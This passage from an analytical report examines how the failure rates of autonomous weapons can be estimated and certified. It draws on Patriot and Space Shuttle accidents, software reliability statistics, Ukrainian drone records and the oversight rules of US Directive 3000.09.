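Scharre also warns of "mass fratricide", in which many identical weapons attack friendly forces together. An average failure rate can hide this danger. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones with the same software, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. If they fail independently, about one fails each day on average, and the chance of ten or more failing on the same day is about one in 10 million. If every failure has a shared cause, such as an error in handling a certain date, the failure rate per drone is the same, but all 1,000 fail together on about one day in 1,000.

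Shared causes also make a large fleet's record less informative. After 300 days without a failure, a fleet of 1,000 drones has 300,000 drone-days of experience. If failures are independent, this shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 per drone per day. If failures are always shared, the record amounts to only 300 independent trials, and the bound is one in 100.

Real fleets probably fall somewhere in between. Shared classification criteria can expose every Patriot battery to the same mistake, but the Tornado accident also required a silent transponder and a particular flight path. Identical software also has an advantage, because one correction can protect the whole fleet once someone finds a fault.

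### When the enemy looks for the fault

An enemy can make a rare failure common. Suppose a weapon makes a wrongful attack in one of every million randomly chosen scenes. An enemy who captures a copy and can test ten scenes a second will find a scene that triggers a wrongful attack in about 28 hours on average. If the enemy then stages that scene in one of every 100 engagements, the rate of wrongful attacks rises from one in a million to about one in 100.

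The original estimate may have been perfectly accurate for scenes that arise by chance. More random trials would only have made it more precise.

The enemy's advantage may not last, because the trick has to work on a real battlefield as well as in the laboratory, and the army can change the software once it recognises what is happening. But a few disastrous days would not stand out in a failure rate averaged over the weapon's whole life. Scharre lists hacking and manipulation of a weapon's behaviour among the possible causes of mass fratricide. The published accounts of the two Patriot shootdowns mention neither, so the enemy apparently played no part in those accidents.

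### Could better crews or better software prevent them?

Some organisations run complex, dangerous systems for years with very few accidents. The researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call them high-reliability organisations, and their examples include air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. People in these organisations stay wary even when all seems well. They study small failures and let the person who knows most about a problem decide, regardless of rank.

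Hawley accepts part of both theories. In Hawley's view, accidents like the Patriot shootdowns will always be possible, but expert, wary crews would have fewer of them. In 2017 Patriot units still did not qualify as high-reliability organisations, because the Army moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of Patriot's software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

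Poor preparation also played a part when an American cruiser shot down a US Navy jet in December 2024. Seck (2025) reported in *Five minutes of chaos* that investigators found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

Ding doubts that better crews would have made much difference in 2003, because they would have had little time or information to overrule the computer. The carriers and other military units that researchers have studied were often not in combat, so they did not have to balance safety against fighting.

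Ding puts more of the blame on how armed forces buy software. They usually settle the requirements first, and then a contractor designs and builds the system. Operators don't try it until near the end, when changes are expensive. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its crew had reported that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. Years earlier, an engineer with combat experience had argued for a display showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. The finished system had no such display, so operators had to compare successive readings themselves.

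Ding also discusses the Patriot timing error that let a Scud through in 1991. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they doubted anyone would run a battery for so long without restarting it.

These examples are good evidence that procurement contributes to accidents, but they don't show how many accidents better procurement would prevent. Ding studies three sets of accidents and one success, all American, and the success was a program for planning evacuation flights from Kabul. Ding also concedes that the F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory best. Hindsight is also a problem because any large system has many known faults, and investigators pay most attention to those that later killed someone.

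### The chance that the analysis is wrong

If an analysis omits something important, whether nobody knew of it or somebody knew and was ignored, the failure rate it gives may be far too low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be a failure and A be the statement that the analysis is sound. The total probability of failure is then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

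The total risk is the risk if the analysis is right times the chance that it is right, plus the risk if the analysis is wrong times the chance that it is wrong.

The simulator that might omit a weapon's main failure was one case of this, and the formula covers any other kind of mistake. If an analysis puts a weapon's rate of wrongful attacks at one in a million engagements, but there is a 1% chance of an error that makes the true rate one in 100, the total is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in 10,000. With the same doubt about the analysis, other estimates change as follows:

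| Estimate from the analysis | Total after allowing for error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 920 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

The correction hardly matters for a loose threshold, but it accounts for almost all of the risk for a strict one. Adding another safeguard to the calculation might reduce the estimate from one in a million to one in a billion, but the total risk would barely change. A total risk of one in a million would require the chance of a serious error in the analysis to be at most about one in 10,000. By the 3/p rule, showing this from past performance would take about 30,000 comparable analyses without a serious error.

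Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the underlying theory, in the model of the particular system, and in the calculation. Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, yielded 15 megatons when its designers had predicted 4 to 8. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. The fallout contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

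Ord and colleagues use a study of medical journals to gauge roughly how common serious errors are. The study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. A weapon's safety analysis may be checked more than an ordinary paper, but it may also be much longer and rely on secret data that few people can examine. A 1% chance of serious error therefore seems plausible, though the evidence comes from a very different field.

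An error may be as likely to make the estimate too high as too low, but correcting it can lower an estimate of one in a million by at most one in a million, while it can raise the estimate by much more.

An analysis can also contain an error without the system being dangerous. One study put the risk that a particle collider in New York would destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. Five years after the collider started running, other researchers found a flaw in the argument, but their corrected limit was lower, at one in a trillion. The overall risk therefore depends on both the chance that the analysis is wrong and the risk if it is wrong. If most errors in a weapon's analysis would raise the failure rate only to one in 100,000, a 1% chance of error would add one in 10 million.

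### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986, NASA's Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry, Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about one in 100. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

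The record of earlier rockets did not support the managers' estimate. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about one in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might get the failure rate below one in 100, but probably not to one in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that the chance of success for a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

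Managers also drew too much comfort from earlier successes. On several flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster rockets' joints, by up to a third of a ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that nobody fully understood the joint.

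*Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. By the zero-failure formula, the 24 flights before it had shown with 95% confidence only that the loss rate was below about 12%.

In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, after a piece of foam punctured its wing during launch. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) collects several of the formal estimates. The table compares them with Feynman's figures and the outcome.

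| Source of the figure | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|
| Managers, as reported by Feynman | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers, as reported by Feynman | about 1 in 100 |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 |
| NASA's later full-scale analyses | 1 in 161 to 1 in 90 |
| Retrospective estimate for the first flight | 1 in 12 |
| Outcome of 135 flights | 1 in 68 |

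The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the engineers had been right.

The mistaken-model formula would have raised the managers' estimate, but not by enough. Allowing a 1% chance that the true loss rate was one in 100 raises their estimate from one in 100,000 to about one in 9,000. Even a 10% chance that the true rate was one in 50 gives only about one in 500. The managers would have had to doubt most of their analysis to get close to the actual loss rate.

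### Putting a number on the unknown

The obvious objection to the formula is that the chance of error is itself a guess. For the weapon with an estimate of one in a million, a 0.01% chance of error gives a total of about two in a million, and a 10% chance gives about one in 1,000. The result varies by a factor of 500, almost entirely because of the guess.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents the total as a measurement. But anyone who takes the original estimate at face value is also guessing, because they assume the chance of error is zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about *Challenger*. The engineers whose warnings NASA dismissed had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and imprecise expert judgement may be the best guide available when a decision can't wait.

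Ord and colleagues apply their formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should accept official estimates. For the weapon above, the 10% chance that they are right raises the total probability from one in a million to about one in 90,000.

Past failures are evidence of how often to expect surprises. The shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running. Thirteen failures came in the first half of that time and three in the second, so engineers were clearly removing faults. Feynman still thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so his estimate was at least one surprise in 500 engine-missions, whereas NASA's managers claimed one failure in 100,000.

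Benjamin and colleagues compared known and unknown risks across whole programmes. They took a NASA risk model from late in the Shuttle programme, which included the lessons of both accidents, and removed those lessons. Just before the *Challenger* flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed analysis of the known risks would have shown. Nuclear reactors had three core meltdowns in about 15,000 reactor-years, about four times the rate a major 1975 study predicted.

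They turned these comparisons into rough margins for new systems. The last column below applies some of these margins to a system whose known risks add up to one failure in 1,000 uses.

| Circumstances | Unknown risk compared with known risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses, and the failure rate has levelled off | none | 1 in 1,000 |
| Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety comes first | about equal | 1 in 500 |
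| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule matters as much as safety | about 4 times | 1 in 200 |
| Technology well beyond experience, extreme time pressure, safety comes second | up to 9 times | 1 in 100 |

A new autonomous weapon that an army rushed into a war would probably belong in one of the last two rows. For the weapon to meet a limit of one failure in 1,000 uses, its known risks would have to total no more than one in 5,000 or one in 10,000, depending on the row.

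These margins raise a very low estimate much less than the mistaken-model formula does. Multiplying one in a million by ten gives one in 100,000, while the formula's example gave one in 10,000. Benjamin and colleagues prefer to multiply because a measure against a known risk often reduces unknown ones too. After *Columbia*, for instance, NASA began photographing shuttles in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs also helped protect against damage from tiny meteoroids.

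But the rocket data can't show which method is right for a limit of one in a million. Early on, the rockets failed on several per cent of flights or more, so an overlooked risk of one in 10,000 would have been too small to notice. In a weapon whose known risks total one in a million, the same overlooked risk would be a hundred times larger than all the known risks combined.

Engineers can reduce the chance of error without knowing exactly how large that chance is. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team assess the risk as objectively as it can while another plays devil's advocate by trying to show that the danger is real, with each team criticising the other's work. If two independent analyses each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. This holds only if the analysts don't share assumptions, just as two locks on a fuze must not share a cause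 of failure. Two teams that rely on the same range data may well make the same mistake.

Ord and colleagues also suggest checking an analysis against smaller and more common failures. Before 2003, the Army could have compared the number of friendly aircraft that Patriot was predicted to misclassify in exercises with the number it did misclassify. A large difference would have exposed a problem without a shootdown.

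Surprises become rarer with use if people investigate them. For the launch vehicles that Benjamin and colleagues studied, the chance of loss typically halved in about 40 flights, because engineers corrected the cause of each failure. The Shuttle improved less steadily. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) found that its risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights and dropped substantially only after the accidents had revealed the main dangers. But when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, to comply with a workplace-safety directive, more debris hit the shuttles and the risk of losing a crew rose by about 80%.

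Investigators may learn less than they could even from an accident. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

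## Why do autonomous weapons gather so little usable experience?

The investigators of the Patriot shootdowns had too little data on two accidents. An assessor who wants to use a weapon's past as evidence of a low failure rate needs far more data, including records of the uses in which nothing went wrong, because those count as trials too. Civil engineers already have rules for such records.

### "Proven in use"

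IEC 61508, the civil standard for safety electronics, lets engineers argue that software is "proven in use", meaning that it has already run long enough elsewhere without failing. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calculate how many failure-free hours this takes for each of the standard's four safety levels. The standard's own guidance gives different figures, which Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. At 95% confidence, the hours are:

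| Safety level | Failure rate must be below | Ladkin and Littlewood | The standard's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 per hour | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 3 million | 30 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 3 billion |

Both columns follow the 3/p rule. The standard's figures are ten times higher because each level covers a tenfold range of failure rates, and the guidance uses the strict end of the range. A thousand devices running day and night would collect 300,000 hours in under two weeks, but 300 million hours would take them 34 years.

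As in a zero-failure test, hours of operation count as evidence only if the software stays the same and its users notice every failure. The users must also know how many hours or uses there were, and the software must receive the same mix of inputs in the new use as in the old one. Each run must start from the same state, so that nothing left over from one run affects the next. A single-use drone probably meets this last condition better than an air-defence battery that runs for days, because each drone starts up fresh for its only flight.

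Ladkin and Littlewood insist that inputs must occur with the same frequencies in the new use as in the old. In one of their examples, a particular combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. If that combination never occurred in the old use but occurs now and then in the new one, the software will start failing after a perfect record. In another example, developers assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly, a problem that years of use without jamming would not have revealed.

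The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that experience from almost the same conditions isn't good enough, because software contains many sharp choice points where a small change in inputs can cause a large change in behaviour.

Under these rules, no weapon's war record would ever count, because no two battles present the same inputs. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider the standard too harsh. They accept that a small change can make a system much less reliable, but they say this is rare, so the old record is still relevant evidence. It is hard to work out how much less weight that record should carry. Their view seems reasonable for a threshold of one in 1,000, but it is much harder to defend for one in a million, where a single rare input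 can account for most of the risk.

Daniels and Tudor doubt that failure statistics suit software at all. They imagine a program that can't handle 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fails on 29 February 2020. But that record would only have shown that the failure rate was below about one in 12,000 per hour, which is consistent with one failure in four years. The example is more troubling for a fleet, because a thousand copies would have run for 35 million hours, apparently enough for safety level 2, before they all failed together.

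### Few uses

Many weapons are rarely fired. Patriot engaged only 11 targets in the 2003 war, and weapons that choose their own targets have an even shorter documented record.

A Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told *New Scientist* that Ukraine sent ten fully autonomous quadcopters to the front in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. People then flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

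Even if every attack was on a legitimate target, ten flights show only that the rate of wrongful attacks is below 26%, with 95% confidence. The flights may also have shared the same place, weather and enemy, which would make them weaker evidence than ten independent trials.

### What survives a software update

Ukrainian companies train small AI models that they can update quickly. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that target-recognition models need continuous updates with new battlefield data to stay accurate. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count of failure-free hours after any change, unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data.

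An army will usually believe that an update has improved the weapon. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out what that belief is worth. Suppose the old version's failure rate is known to be a, and the assessor has confidence c that the new version is no worse. Before any tests of the new version, its expected failure rate could be as high as:

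1 − c(1 − a)

If the assessor is certain, so that c = 1, this equals a, and the assessor can claim the old failure rate for the new version but no improvement. If the old version fails once in a million uses and the assessor is 99% confident, the result is about one failure in 100 uses. This is because the assessor has not said how much worse the new version might be, so the formula treats any worse version as failing every time.

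A few successful tests rule out a version that always fails, but one only slightly worse than the old version is harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing their driverless car would need after an update. In their calculation, the old version has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles that an assessor with 90% prior confidence requires. The same formula works for a weapon with a limit of one wrongful attack in 1,000 uses. The old version of that weapon would need about 750 uses without a wrongful attack, given the same prior confidence that it meets a goal 100 times stricter than the limit.

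| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a fatality | Further uses without a wrongful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | about 210 |
| 80% | 170 million | about 1,900 |

If the assessor is 80% confident in the update, the new version needs more testing than the old one did. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version met its design goal, but the 10% doubt about that version and the 20% doubt about the update may add up, so the assessor can count on only 70% confidence that the new version meets the goal.

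An army that could justify 99% confidence that each update does not make a weapon worse could still count much of the weapon's earlier record as evidence of its reliability. But if each update independently has a 1% chance of making the weapon worse, the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 11% with monthly updates and 41% with weekly ones.

Littlewood and colleagues show that using what assessors know about the old version as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly better. Suppose the old version had a 90% chance of being perfect and a 10% chance of having a failure rate of one in 100. The update leaves a perfect version perfect and reduces a bad version's failure rate to one in 1,000. After 1,000 successes with the new version, the old prior gives an expected failure rate of about one in 21 million. The correct figure is about one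 in 25,000, because a bad version is much more likely to pass the test after the update than before it.

### The enemy changes the conditions

A good record in Afghanistan would not have predicted how the X2, a reconnaissance drone made by the American company Skydio, performed in Ukraine. Skydio designed it to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was rare in Iraq and Afghanistan. Its radio used fixed frequencies. In Ukraine, Russian jamming cut its communications and shortened its range, according to CSIS. Skydio staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 to help develop a replacement.

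Jamming also changed which drones Ukraine used. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable have no radio signal to jam, and by September 2026 they made up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20% (Vivdych 2026, *20% to 70%*). Both armies also put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery to deceive people and software.

Old experience can still count if the earlier conditions were harder. Salako and colleagues divide a system's work into types of demand. If the failure rate for each type is the same in the old and new conditions, and the difficult types were more common in the old ones, the overall failure rate must be lower in the new ones. Suppose a drone fails once in 100 flights under heavy jamming and once in 10,000 otherwise. If half its past flights faced heavy jamming, it failed about once in 200 flights. If only a tenth of its future flights do, it will fail about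 once in 900, so the old record gives a cautious estimate.

Wrongful attacks may be harder to avoid on a front line than in a town behind it because there are more decoys and more jamming, but easier to avoid because there are probably fewer civilians. A drone could complete thousands of flights over trenches without ever being tested at telling a delivery van from an army truck in traffic.

### Who was hit?

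Ukrainian crews began using software that guides a drone through the last part of its flight because jamming often cuts the link to the pilot. Jamming can also cut the video. In 2024 the maker of one such system, who had delivered more than 10,000 units, told The Christian Science Monitor that crews couldn't always confirm strikes visually because electronic warfare was heavy around valuable targets. He was sure of three destroyed tanks and many hits on logistics targets.

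Missing results are not a random sample, because a drone that loses its video link is probably in conditions where its software is also more likely to make mistakes. Suppose an army uses 10,000 drones, finds no wrongful attack among 9,900 of them, and loses track of the other 100. The army can't rule out from its records that all 100 hit the wrong target, which would be a rate of one in 100. To support a claim that the rate is at most one in 1,000 without making assumptions about the lost drones, it would have to find out what happened to nearly all of them.

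Wrongful attacks are more likely to become known in a city. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone guided entirely by AI headed for propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, which cites the *New York Times*. The reporters could name the dead, but the Russian operators may have recorded the flight only as a miss, if they recorded it at all.

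Even when the victims are known, that isn't enough to tell whether the weapon failed. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) reports that V2U drones have attacked groups of people, including at markets. These were unintended engagements if Russian commanders meant the drones to attack soldiers, but not if the commanders meant them to attack crowds.

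### Secret results

Armies have good reasons to hide how well their weapons work. A published list of the situations in which a drone picks the wrong target would help the enemy create those situations. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt the software on their drones so that Russia can't copy it from a captured one, which also prevents outsiders from checking which version flew.

An army can use its own records while keeping them secret, but nobody else can check them. Secrecy also stops countries from learning from each other's mistakes, and it may leave outside assessors with only the figures an army chooses to release, which in Ukraine are mostly about successes.

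### What the war in Ukraine has recorded

Most of the now very large combat record comes from drones whose targets people choose. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that only 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024 definitely had AI guidance, although the true number may have been much higher. According to Trench Art, AI guidance spread widely among short-range drones in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026.

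| Weapons and period | Figure | Source of the figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Ukrainian drones, 2025 | 819,737 hits confirmed by video | Ukraine's defence ministry | Misses and wrongful attacks |
| All Ukrainian drones, January to mid-July 2026 | More than 1 million verified hits | Ukraine's defence ministry | Misses and wrongful attacks |
| Drones with autonomous navigation, by early 2025 | 70–80% success, up from 10–20% | Interviews by CSIS | What the other 20–30% hit |
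| Hornet drones, three months to September 2026 | More than 10,000 used | An unnamed defence source | Hits, misses and wrongful attacks |
| Ukrainian air defences against jet drones, September 2026 | 55% shot down | Euromaidan Press | Use of automatic modes, and wrongful engagements |

The first two rows come from the ministry's *Army of Drones bonus program delivers results* and *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026). The ministry has a strong incentive to report success, but it requires evidence of each hit. Crews earn points for verified hits and can spend the points on new drones and other equipment. This encourages them to submit videos of successful attacks, but they have no similar reason to submit one of a drone hitting a civilian car.

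The improvement to 70–80% is impressive, and it is plausible because the software keeps the weapon flying when the radio link fails. CSIS based the figure on interviews with officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the software. The figure also counts a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target as a success. That may be accurate enough to disable a truck in a field, but the same error could kill people in a house next to the target.

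A weapon's hit rate and its rate of wrongful attacks can change independently. If 75 in 100 drones hit their targets, the other 25 may all have crashed in empty fields, or several may have hit civilians. Better guidance could raise both rates, because a drone that used to crash when it lost its signal could then reach and attack a target that its pilot or software had misidentified.

The Hornet, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, has the most relevant record. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reported that the Hornet can detect, track and attack targets autonomously, and that most of its strikes used AI guidance and targeting. This doesn't show how many targets the software chose. In the CSIS study, people still made the decision to attack, and *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler,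 2026) found that drone autonomy "still requires significant pilot involvement". Strikes on targets that a pilot picked provide little evidence of how the software would choose.

Air defences in Ukraine have had many targets. Russia launched more than 100,000 drones and 2,400 missiles at the country in 2025, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Analysts record huge rise in Russian glide bomb, missile and drone strikes* (2025). The 55% figure for jet drones in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) measures how often the defences stopped an attack. It can't show how safe an automatic mode would be for friendly aircraft, because attacks by enemy drones don't test that.

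Official tests fill only part of the gap. The OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), another AI-generated summary, reports that Ukraine's defence ministry and its technology agency Brave1 tested AI drones from seven companies against moving ground targets, and that six passed. A pass shows that a drone can find and strike a moving vehicle, but it is evidence about wrongful attacks only if the testers also included vehicles that the drone was supposed to leave alone.

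### A shortage of uses or of records?

Ukraine's drones hit about 200,000 targets in June 2026, and its forces used about 110 Hornets a day that summer. If every one of those hits or flights counted as a trial, and none was a wrongful attack, the time needed to support a limit at 95% confidence would be:

| Limit on wrongful attacks | Trials needed | At the rate of all drone hits | At the rate of Hornet flights |
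|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 11 hours | 4 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4–5 days | 9 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 15 months | 75 years |

The column for all drones greatly overstates the usable experience, because it mixes many designs and most of the pilots chose the targets themselves. But the Hornet column challenges the claim that operational experience is always the limit. For a threshold of one in 1,000, a single type of drone flies often enough to finish the count between monthly updates, though a record of what each drone attacked is missing.

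Ukraine has started to collect some of this information. In January 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, ordered the launch of Mission Control, a system in which crews record the drone type, launch point, route and mission, according to the ministry's *Mykhailo Fedorov signs order to launch Mission Control*. He said the data from the points system were "not enough". By early March, crews had filed more than 150,000 reports, the ministry wrote in *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem*.

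Mission Control records missions as well as hits, so it could supply the missing count of uses. But dividing hits by its 150,000 reports wouldn't give a hit rate, because the system also covers reconnaissance, supply and evacuation flights. To support a claim about wrongful attacks, each record would also need to include the software version, whether a person or the software chose the target, and what was actually there.

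Establishing what was there takes the most work, but an army would not have to do it for every flight. It could choose missions at random before launch and send a second drone to watch each one, much as the Ukrainians checked on their ten quadcopters afterwards. About 3,000 watched missions without a wrongful attack would support an upper limit of one wrongful attack per 1,000 missions. The choice has to be random because crews who pick which flights to report will tend to pick the successful ones. Watching would still be hard where jamming is worst and on long flights, since a Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres.

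Some flights also provide more useful evidence than others. If a civilian is near the target on only one flight in 100, 10,000 flights include about 100 chances to attack a civilian by mistake. Even if the drone never made that mistake, the flights would show with 95% confidence only that it does so in fewer than about 3% of those encounters. For a weapon intended for use in towns, relevant experience may therefore be scarce even after many flights. Collecting it in real attacks would expose civilians to a weapon whose failure rate is still unknown.

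Better records would not be enough to certify a failure rate below one in a million. At its 2026 rate of use, the Hornet would need 75 years to build up enough experience, and with monthly updates it would go through about 900 versions in that time.

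## How can a weapon be approved when its failure rate has not been shown?

No army will wait 75 years for a drone to build up a record before using it, so officials approve weapons on weaker evidence. The American rules for autonomous weapons, for example, require tests, reviews and signatures but do not specify a permitted failure rate.

### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. Together with training and tactics, the tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected and keeps its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those bounds must break off the attack or get input from an operator.

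Scharre (2023) compared this text with the 2012 version and found that "ensure" had become "provide sufficient confidence", a change he called a softer requirement. The limit on area was also new. The softer wording is more honest, because no test can ensure that a weapon will work. But the directive doesn't define "sufficient", so a reviewer could call either 300 or 3 million failure-free trials sufficient.

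Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must again before it enters service. The first time, they check that the design limits the risk to people and objects that aren't targets, and that plans for testing exist. The second time, they check the testing. They also confirm that somebody will watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings, and that engineers can quickly reprogram it to correct unintended behaviour found in use. The directive therefore provides for faults that are found only once the weapon is in service.

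Some weapons skip the senior review and go through ordinary approval. The main exemption covers weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment rather than people. Patriot's automatic mode seems to qualify, although it contributed to the shootdown of the F/A-18 in 2003. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

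An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. If a drone's software is updated monthly, someone has to decide each month whether the change is substantial.

Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the reviewers are. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review. After the 2023 revision, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed.

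### Where the number should be

The directive gives no figure for unintended engagements, but it makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, so numbers may exist in other documents. The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all the parts of a weapon that don't use AI. For the AI itself, testers must show that it is robust "according to design requirements". That wording would allow a requirement to classify 90% of vehicles correctly as well as a requirement to classify 99.9999% correctly.

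One can reasonably argue against a single limit for all weapons, because a mistake by a torpedo in an empty sea does less harm than a mistake by a drone in a town. Fuze engineers solved a similar problem by setting a separate limit for each stage of a munition's life. The Pentagon could likewise set limits per encounter with a friendly or civilian object, with different figures for a few classes of weapon.

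The White House memorandum of June 2026 set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive. It also ordered a yearly review, which according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The White House wants AI that is reliable, and defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. That definition doesn't set a failure rate either, though the memorandum calls for standard methods of testing AI within 120 days.

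Britain and NATO use similar language. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British rules from November 2024 call for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These phrases make people responsible for a weapon, but nobody can work out from them how many trials it needs.

American weapons also need a legal review, including a review under the law of war. That law forbids attacks that don't distinguish between military targets and civilians. It doesn't specify how often a weapon may confuse the two, so the lawyers rely on the testers for the error rate and then judge for themselves whether it is acceptable.

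### Who checks the tests?

When a rule requires sufficient confidence without defining it, much depends on who decides. In the Pentagon, the independent judge is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983, after rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests. Under Directive 3000.09, the office judges whether the tests of the weapons it oversees were rigorous enough and sets the standards for collecting data once weapons are in service.

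In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shed functions that were redundant or that the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report that Congress's Government Accountability Office published on 30 June 2026, examined the results. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) released a letter to Hegseth that gives the main figures:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
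| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Weapon programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| Programmes per civilian post | 2.1 | 5.8 |

The last row is a simple division and leaves out military staff. The list held between 237 and 266 programmes from 2021 to 2024, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). The staff cuts don't fully explain why the list shrank, since some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee others.

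The office's remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they didn't know well. One of those fields was electronic warfare, a worrying gap for drones that have to work under jamming. The order also ended support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which manages the Pentagon's test data, and some staff had no access to those data for about two months.

GAO concluded that weapons are now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", though it did not confirm any case. Some of its evidence comes from interviews with people who had seen colleagues lose their jobs, and they might be inclined to stress the damage. But auditors would have difficulty finding a shortfall that nobody has documented, so the lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring.

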